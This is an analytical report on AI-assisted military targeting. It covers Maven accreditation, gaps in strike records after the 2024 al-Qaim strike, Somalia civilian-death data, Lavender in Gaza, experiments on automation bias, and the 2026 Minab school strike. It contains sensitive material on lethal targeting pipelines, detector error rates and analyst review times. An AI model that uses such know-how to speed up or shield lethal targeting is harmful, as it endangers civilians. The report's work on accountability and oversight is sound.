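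Chiulli's memo appears to have had more effect in about a month than the inspector general and GAO had on Maven over several years, partly because the faults were easier to fix. Engineers can switch on logging or restrict a user's access fairly quickly, whereas GAO was asking the Pentagon to rewrite policies and contracts. Another reason is that a programme is not supposed to field software until the authorising official approves it, but can carry on while the Pentagon considers a GAO recommendation.

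The official also has a definite standard to apply. Security rules require a system to limit access and record what users do, and a scan can count the weaknesses in its code. A supplier can dispute whether a weakness matters, but it cannot easily deny that a log is missing. Few AI requirements are this specific. The Pentagon has no general limit on how often a targeting model may mistake a bus for a launcher, so an official who thought the error rate was too high would first have to persuade others what the limit should be.

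Timing and independence also helped. The Army still had only a prototype, and further agreements were open to competition, so Anduril's team had a commercial reason to make repairs. Chiulli worked for the chief information officer, not the office buying the system. But the memo did not stop the programme, and the Army continued its exercises. The threat of refusal may have been enough to prompt the repairs, or the publicity may have speeded up those that remained.

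This power covers only part of what an auditor needs. A security log records who signed in and what they opened, but not necessarily which target the software recommended, the model's confidence level, or whether the officer considered an alternative. Even with excellent access controls and a complete list of users, investigators could be unable to establish why a system ranked one building above another. An official would have the same power over those matters only if the Pentagon made recommendation logs and tested error rates conditions of fielding a targeting system.

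The arrangement for Maven may also be less independent than the one for NGC2. In the March 2026 memo, Feinberg moved the job of authorising official for the Maven Smart System from NGA to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. That office also oversees CDAO, which is taking over management of the system. The change could shorten delays, since the people who approve the software will be closer to those who manage it. But an authorising official who finds faults like those in NGC2 will have to report them to an under secretary whose staff are responsible for delivering the system.

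## The February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria: can AI's part be traced?

In March 2026 journalists asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, whether AI had helped choose the target of a US air strike in Iraq two years earlier, in which a student died. Central Command gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. The software in question was Maven, whose early contracts had no well-defined requirements.

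### From the strike to the two answers

On 28 January 2024 a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three American service members. The US began its response at 4 p.m. Washington time on 2 February (midnight in Iraq). US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria with more than 125 precision munitions, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Statement on U.S. Strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2024). The targets included command centres, supply sites and stores of rockets and drones belonging to Iranian forces and allied militias.

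Some of the strikes hit al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, died there when a strike hit a parked car a few metres away. His brother Anmar described the death in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), which Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published as part of a joint investigation with The Independent. Airwars' file on the incident cites local reports that up to three civilians were killed and 15 wounded in that part of the town. US forces blamed some of the damage on a secondary explosion.

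Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, gave Bloomberg News an interview for its article *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. Bloomberg reported that Maven's algorithms had helped narrow the targets for the more than 85 strikes. Moore said the software helped find potential targets but did not verify them, and that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end".

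The military took almost 11 months to acknowledge any civilian deaths. On 31 December 2024 CJTF-OIR, the US-led task force fighting Islamic State, included the strikes near al-Qaim and the Syrian town of al-Mayadeen in a quarterly report on civilian harm. The task force found that two civilian deaths "more likely than not" resulted from a US strike, but did not specify the country. A letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family followed in January 2025.

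That July the Department of Defense told Congress that its operations in 2024 had killed two civilians in all. They were a man killed in an air strike in Iraq in early February and a child killed at a weapons range in Syria, according to The Dallas Express. One of the two deaths acknowledged in December seems to be missing from that total, and the Pentagon does not appear to have explained why.

When the journalists asked about AI in 2026, a Central Command spokesperson said that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had followed the strike and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) also reports Central Command's claim that the analysts had vetted the target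 and estimated the likely collateral damage without error.

### What the answers prove

The two answers can both be true. Investigators who never asked about software would find no indication that it was used, and their files would not help anyone who asked later. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessors have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

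The second answer is still surprising, because it should be easy to compare Central Command's targets with the strikes in the task force's report. Central Command had counted its targets, so it must have had a list of them, and the report gives map references for the strikes it reviewed.

Moore's statement may also have been too broad. Bloomberg linked AI to all of the more than 85 strikes in a paraphrase, but quoted Moore as saying only that Central Command had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Maven may have found only some of the targets on the final list.

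Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second answer implies the military is "not keeping a record" of its targeting assessments. Three other explanations are also possible.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Nobody kept a record | Maven's settings from February 2024 show that it did not save its detections, or that it deleted them later |
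| Records exist, but the harm review did not use them | A search of Maven's logs finds a detection at al-Qaim that is missing from the review's files |
| The spokesperson had no access to the records | An inspector general or congressional committee with the right clearance asks the same question and gets an answer |
| Maven had no part in choosing this target | The target file shows that someone found the site by other means, and complete logs contain no detection there |

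The strike can be audited only if someone kept records. If they exist, an investigator with access could still reconstruct the decision, and the military could fix the problem by making harm reviewers consult Maven's logs. Either way, two years after a death that the military acknowledged, it could not or would not give the public a consistent account of whether AI was involved.

Even a record of Maven's detection would not show why al-Rawi died. Maven might have correctly identified a militia site and the planners then underestimated the blast. The public record does not show whether the parked car was the intended target. An investigator would have to establish whether the software contributed, whether its output was wrong, and whether an officer would have decided differently without it.

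### The contents of a strike record

An investigator would need at least seven pieces of information about each detection that led to a strike. The table gives an example of each, using the invented vehicle detector, and compares them with the Pentagon's traceable principle and a label used by NGA, the government's imagery agency. NGA introduced the label in 2025, after the al-Qaim strike, and puts it on intelligence products that software has generated without human involvement. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the label indicates that the product "has not been touched by human hands".

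| Field | Invented entry | Traceable principle | NGA's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Detector 2.3 | Design documents, with no link to a strike | Not mentioned in public descriptions |
| Input | Stored copy of 30 seconds of drone video | "Data sources" in general | Not mentioned |
| Output | "Missile launcher", with map reference | Not covered | Marks the product as machine-made |
| Confidence | 74% | Not covered | Not mentioned |
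| Reviewer | Analyst 12, who watched the video once | Not covered | States that nobody has handled the product |
| Changes | Label accepted; officer moved the aim point 15 metres | Not covered | Not mentioned |
| Time | Detection 16:02; approval 16:03; strike 16:20 | Not covered | Not mentioned |

A programme could meet the traceable principle by keeping excellent records of design and training data and still be unable to answer the journalists' question about al-Qaim. The pilot scheme for accrediting AI models that NGA (2024) announced has the same limit. It evaluates how developers build and test models, which might help an investigator decide whether a model was generally sound, but not whether it contributed to a particular strike.

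NGA's label does apply to individual products, and it gives commanders a useful warning. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* describes it as a template for every "machine-generated" product that no person has touched. But Moore said a person checks the result of every step that involves AI. Once an analyst has checked a detection and passed it on, it may no longer qualify for the label, and the officer who approves the strike might never learn that software found the target. NGA has not said publicly whether the label or another marking must stay with the information.

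The seven fields also need a shared reference number, because the evidence may be split between NGA, the Maven Smart System and the task force's harm review. Without one, an investigator who obtained all three sets of files might be unable to match them.

Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Nobody could keep these records by hand at that rate. The system should also store the recommendations that analysts reject. If an analyst accepted 998 out of 1,000, an investigator would have reason to doubt that the analyst was really checking them.

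Central Command could tell a family whether AI had helped to identify the target without declassifying the record or publishing how the military finds targets. Dorsey argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

### The 2019 strike at Barisha

An earlier strike shows how long AI's part can stay hidden. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home from a day's work at an olive press. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the car, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right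 arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so Barakat could not have known to ask the first reviewers to examine the software.

In the al-Qaim case, an official spoke about AI in general terms, and nobody could link it to a particular strike. There is a specific account of what the software did at Barisha, but it comes from a journalist's reporting seven years later.

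If that account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha. The mistake, on Barakat's account, was to treat the people in it as a threat, which a more accurate detector would not have prevented. A strike record might show what the commander knew about the car besides its location, and how much time passed between the detection and the order to attack.

### AI at each step of the kill chain

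Maven's detections are only one way AI can influence a strike. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a 2026 Airwars project with the research organisation AI Now Institute, divides targeting into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment afterwards. It follows a fictional attack through these stages, using types of AI that militaries already have.

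In the story, an algorithm scans satellite images and flags 12 sites with unusual activity. One is a disused community centre, and the army starts tracking every phone that enters it. Software intercepts a text message from one phone and translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst on duty does not speak the dialect, and the human translator is unavailable.

The system then matches the phone to a man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his contacts, movements and social media posts. Seven is the threshold for treating someone as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Later, a drone's software identifies trucks, crates and "military-aged males" at the community centre, and the analyst recommends an urgent strike.

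A record of the drone's detections would not show the possible mistranslation that set off the emergency. Even a complete log of Christo's score might list evidence that the analyst never opened. Investigators tracing AI's part would therefore need the seven fields for every model that influenced the decision, including the translation software. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, told Democracy Now! that these algorithms are "chained together", each with its own flaws.

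The story is an illustration and does not show how often such errors occur. It combines many weaknesses in a single attack, whereas a real unit might have a translator on duty or give the analyst an hour. It is more useful for suggesting where to look for weaknesses than as evidence about any actual strike.

### Did civilian deaths rise because of Maven?

There is no public record of AI's part in individual strikes, so Shabibi, who also worked on the al-Rawi investigation, looked for a pattern across many. According to Manson, Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' data for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

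| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

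The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Shabibi acknowledges this change and adds that officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

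The increase in strikes also began before Maven could have caused it. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) reported in November 2017 that one monitoring group had already counted nearly 30 strikes that year. After Trump loosened the rules again in his second term, US forces carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined (DeCamp, 2026, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*). Maven had been available for years by then, which suggests that policy matters more than software, although Maven also had far more users in 2025 than before.

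Maven may still have contributed to the increase in strikes that the comparison attributes to policy, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster. Its early models were also unreliable in new terrain and uncertain conditions, where Manson reports that they detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

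Investigations of individual strikes have not resolved the question either. According to the Mail & Guardian, a secret military inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting. Faulty intelligence can come from an informant, an analyst or a model, so the finding is too general to show whether AI played a part.

The comparison therefore cannot separate AI's effect from that of a more intense campaign under looser rules. Shabibi largely accepts this, writing that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The data are consistent with the article's more careful claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they do not show that Maven increased harm either. The same lack of evidence undermines Palantir's claim, made in response to the article, that Maven's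 technology is critical to protecting civilians.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules. It would also have to account for the possibility that commanders use Maven more often for hurried or difficult targets. Researchers cannot do this now because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. In Somalia, they also have less official information about the results. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

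## Human approval of machine recommendations: Gaza and the experiments

In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that a person checks every step of targeting that involves AI. This protects civilians only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza suggests that approval can become a formality, although the Israeli military denies this. In controlled experiments, people often accept bad advice from a machine when they have nothing to check it against, but soldiers and cadets in several studies distrusted or ignored it.

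### Lavender and Gospel

Israel set up a targeting directorate in 2019, partly because its air force used to run out of targets after a few weeks of fighting, according to RUSI. Israel has since reportedly used several decision-support systems, including Gospel and Lavender. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites to bomb. Lavender marks people as suspected militants. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when people Lavender had marked went home, often to their families (The Conversation).

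Most public information about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published on 3 April 2024. The investigation draws on testimony from six intelligence officers, as Utrecht University notes. The officers are anonymous, so outsiders cannot question them or find out how much of the process each one saw.

By their account, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. Ynetnews reports that the military approved its extensive use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of its results and concluded that it was right 90% of the time. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), officers received sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer described being a "rubber stamp" who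 spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among those 3,700. At 20 seconds per name, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes per name, it would have taken about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 40 people. The military therefore seems to have been able to do a longer check, although ten minutes may not be enough to establish whether someone is a militant.

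The Israeli military rejected this account. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its analysts must examine each target independently. A spokesman called Lavender "a mere database" for cross-checking existing information (UPI, 2024). An article in the legal journal JUSTICE adds that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The military had been more open in November 2023, when it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a press article copied in the AI Incident Database.

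Both accounts include human approval, and they differ more about what officers did in practice than about the formal procedure. An army can order its analysts to examine every target and still press them to produce targets faster than they can examine them. One intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets".

Specialists disagree about how much of the reporting to believe. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) consider the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, the commanders who set those levels bear much of the responsibility, because a lower level puts more innocent people on the list before any officer reviews it.

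RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, and that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the military used its digital tools. The 20-second figure is therefore one officer's testimony, not an average for the army. A log of when each officer opened and approved each target would show how long approvals took, if the military kept one and let investigators see it.

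### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. The experiments on military tasks have mostly tested errors of commission.

The most worrying results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

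| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial accuracy | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% of cases | 67% of cases |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants followed the robot even though it had warned them that it could make mistakes and they believed that innocent people would die in the scenario if they were wrong. But the participants were not military personnel, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real target identification. Participants also could not look at the evidence again, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55%. The study is therefore better evidence about uncertain people who cannot recheck what they saw than about trained analysts who can replay a video.

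An older experiment produced a similar result with a simpler task, in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. According to *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, 35% chose the person an AI had named, while nobody chose that person without the AI's advice. One participant explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie".

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested who is most likely to rely on a machine, using a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst. Some were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way.

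People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge seems to make them cautious. Horowitz and Kahn counted switches to both right and wrong answers, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often they made mistakes.

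In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it had not, whereas testing made little difference to the public.

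Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. Their estimate adjusts for participants' practice scores and background in AI, but it cannot separate the effect of being a cadet from that of the three years between the surveys, when AI became much more familiar. The cadets were also students who had not yet served as officers, and one of the three researchers works at West Point.

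### When people distrust the machine

The largest of the military experiments found the opposite of automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real AI targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants used information from either the system or human intelligence officers to decide whether to approve strikes.

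*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved more strikes when the information came from people rather than AI, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), explanations from the AI led to more thoughtful evaluations of its recommendations.

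This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Shereshevsky nonetheless calls it a single study with clear limitations. Its main finding is about willingness to approve strikes, not the ability to catch errors. An officer who rejected a fifth of recommendations at random would approve fewer strikes than one who accepted them all, but would be no better at telling a militant from a civilian. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce the pressure for more targets that officers in Gaza described.

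In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that people may ignore a machine's output. They asked 81 Australian cadets and trainee officers to operate a simulated remote gun protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which someone appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on decisions to shoot, apparently because participants trusted their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

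Surveys of senior officers also show that their trust in AI is conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate hypothetical military AI systems. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted systems more if people kept some control over them and if international rules governed their use. These are stated attitudes, and an officer who expresses caution in a survey may behave differently at the end of a long shift.

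Rejecting a correct machine recommendation can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. Automation contributed to three deaths in 2003, in two accidents involving the Patriot air defence system. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A check that made officers reject more recommendations, correct or not, would have prevented some of these deaths but risked causing others.

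### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast may come from whether participants could see the evidence. Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory, whereas the Australians could see the phone or the rifle and the cadets had a guide to the aircraft. The groups also differed in training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software vulnerabilities, reviews research on civilian tasks that supports this explanation. In that research, explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. In targeting, a link to the original video would therefore probably help an analyst more than a well-written paragraph about why the software chose a building. Over-reliance is a more pressing problem with language models because their fluent explanations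 make them seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation can also reduce over-reliance, but it is not enough on its own. Holbrook's participants decided first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They needed more than a first impression to weigh against the robot's answer.

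Time matters because people are more likely to skip verification when they have too much to think about. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a detector may therefore make analysts less likely to catch its remaining errors, because they get used to it being right.

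### Minutes per alert: an invented example

Suppose an army uses the hypothetical vehicle detector from the toolkit section across a whole region, and its error rates are the same as in its second test. In one day the detector examines 50,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers and the rest are civilian.

- Correct alerts: 91% of the 20 launchers, or about 18.
- False alerts: 0.2% of the 49,980 civilian vehicles, or about 100.
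- Share of alerts that are false: 100 out of 118, or 85%.

Most alerts are again false, because civilian vehicles far outnumber launchers.

Two analysts each have five hours a day to review alerts, or 600 minutes in all, which allows about five minutes per alert. The army then sends out ten times as many drones over similar traffic. The detector now produces about 1,180 alerts a day, so the same two analysts have 30 seconds for each. Keeping the five-minute review would take 20 analysts.

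The next table shows how the review might affect each batch of 118 alerts. The rates at which analysts reject false alerts and accept correct ones are assumptions, because no published study reports them for such a system.

| Review | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts accepted | Vehicles approved as targets | Civilian vehicles among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 0% | 100% | 118 | 100 (85%) |
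| 30 seconds, same video | 50% | 95% | 67 | 50 (75%) |
| Five minutes, same video | 80% | 95% | 37 | 20 (54%) |
| Five minutes, separate source | 98% | 90% | 18 | 2 (11%) |

Giving analysts more time removes many of the errors, but if they have only the original video, more than half of the targets they approve are still civilian. The dust that caused the detector's errors can mislead them too. A separate source, such as radar or a report from someone on the ground, is less likely to fail in the same conditions. If that source wrongly confirms only 2% of civilian vehicles, two of the 100 false alerts get through. A written summary that another model produced from the same video would look like a second source but would repeat many of the detector's mistakes.

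Even the best review in the table approves two civilian vehicles and rejects two real launchers that the detector had found. Analysts who see 85 false alerts in every 100 may also start to dismiss the correct ones, because frequent false alarms can lead people to stop using a system. The army would not know its analysts' real error rates unless it measured them, for example by mixing in test alerts with known answers.

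Real systems may need far more reviewers. At Maven's reported capacity of 1,000 recommendations an hour, five-minute reviews would occupy 83 analysts at a time. If the army has fewer, it can leave some recommendations unused or raise the confidence level at which the detector issues an alert. It can also shorten the reviews, which, unlike the other two options, weakens the check on each target.

Even a perfect check for errors would not limit the scale of an attack. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. In the past they left many alone, sometimes because they could not find or process them all. Shereshevsky argues that AI weakens this restraint, and suggests stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that use it.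 The argument is theoretical, and it is unclear whether an army without AI would cause much less destruction in a war as bitter as the one in Gaza.

### Conditions for a real check

The experiments and the example suggest four conditions for human approval to catch errors. The published rules of the United States, Britain, NATO and Japan only partly cover them.

| Condition | What the published frameworks specify |
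|---|---|
| Enough time for each recommendation | None appears to set a minimum |
| Evidence from a separate source | Britain recommends a specialist's check on outputs that support risky decisions, but does not require separate evidence |
| Authority to refuse | Several require a way to switch off a faulty system; none appears to protect an analyst who rejects many recommendations |
| Recorded reasons | None appears to require the reviewer's reasons for accepting or rejecting a target |

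The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" specifies none of the four, even for the weapons it covers. Several frameworks, including the Political Declaration of 2023 and the Pentagon's toolkit, call for training, and the West Point results give some reason to think that training helps. But a well-trained analyst with 30 seconds and a single video clip has little opportunity to use it. In September 2026, months after a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

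An officer with the formal power to reject a target may still avoid using it if commanders judge the unit by the number of targets it produces. Requiring a written reason would at least slow approval, because typing one sentence could take as long as the whole check that the Israeli officer described.

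## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces had used Palantir's Maven Smart System to prepare targets for that day. According to press accounts of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, the intelligence on the site was years out of date, commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, and some staff relied on Maven for a check it did not make.

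### The strike and the dead

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images show that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reported that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has. Later accounts mention two missiles, but *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026), an Associated Press reconstruction from July, lists the number of munitions among the unanswered questions.

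Nobody has published a complete list of the dead, and the totals differ.

| Who gives the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Chair of the UN mission, March | More than 168 | "The vast majority" |
| Iranian state media | 168 in one report, 182 in another | Most of them, or 168 |
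| Iranian officials, as Reuters reported in July | More than 175 | No separate figure |

*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the prosecutor's count of 156, which is the most detailed: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN mission's September figure is almost the same, so about 156 is the best available estimate. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own count.

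### From an old record to a missile

The error began in a database maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which planners use for target coordinates. It still listed the school building as part of the naval base. By 2018 a satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a public website.

In a letter of 13 July, 25 senators cited press reports that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school (U.S. Senate (2026)). The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the Pentagon had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate military target (Kaine (2026)).

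Commanders had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the war. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), The New Arab's summary of a CNN report. The alerts warned senior officials that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams quotes CNN. Two of CNN's three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

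The number of targets helps to explain the rush. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages one target about every 86 seconds, though this doesn't measure how long each check took, because planners had drawn up lists beforehand and several people could work at once. But with Maven's help, staff reportedly built and vetted target lists in minutes, which had previously taken hours.

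A person then approved the strike. The missile seems to have hit the building that planners had chosen. The New York Times found that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time as the attacks on the base. More accurate missiles or better object recognition in drone video would therefore not have saved the school. To prevent the strike, someone had to discover that the building was no longer military.

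### The inquiry and the official statements

Most of this account comes from anonymous officials. The claims about AI come mainly from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI.

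In public, officials have conceded much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Cooper also called the case "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That description is hard to reconcile with satellite images, which show a wall and separate entrances. President Trump first blamed Iran, and on 24 June said, "I don't think it was us". In July Trump said that old intelligence or a US mistake was "possible".

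In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a human error of a kind common in wartime. This seems to contradict Bloomberg's report, but the officials spoke less than two weeks after the strike, before the inquiry had reported. The two accounts are also compatible, since people created and kept the false record, and software may then have led other people to trust it.

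The Pentagon's investigators worked outside the usual procedure. After a strike, the military normally does a battle damage assessment in three phases. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its target. In this case they took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, DIA analysts normally study all relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this phase by early July. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

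A US official defended it, saying that a general from outside Central Command was leading a separate inquiry meant to replace the third phase. Using an outsider made the inquiry more independent. But the general submitted a first version in April to Central Command, the organisation under investigation, which was still holding it in July. The official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and had several layers.

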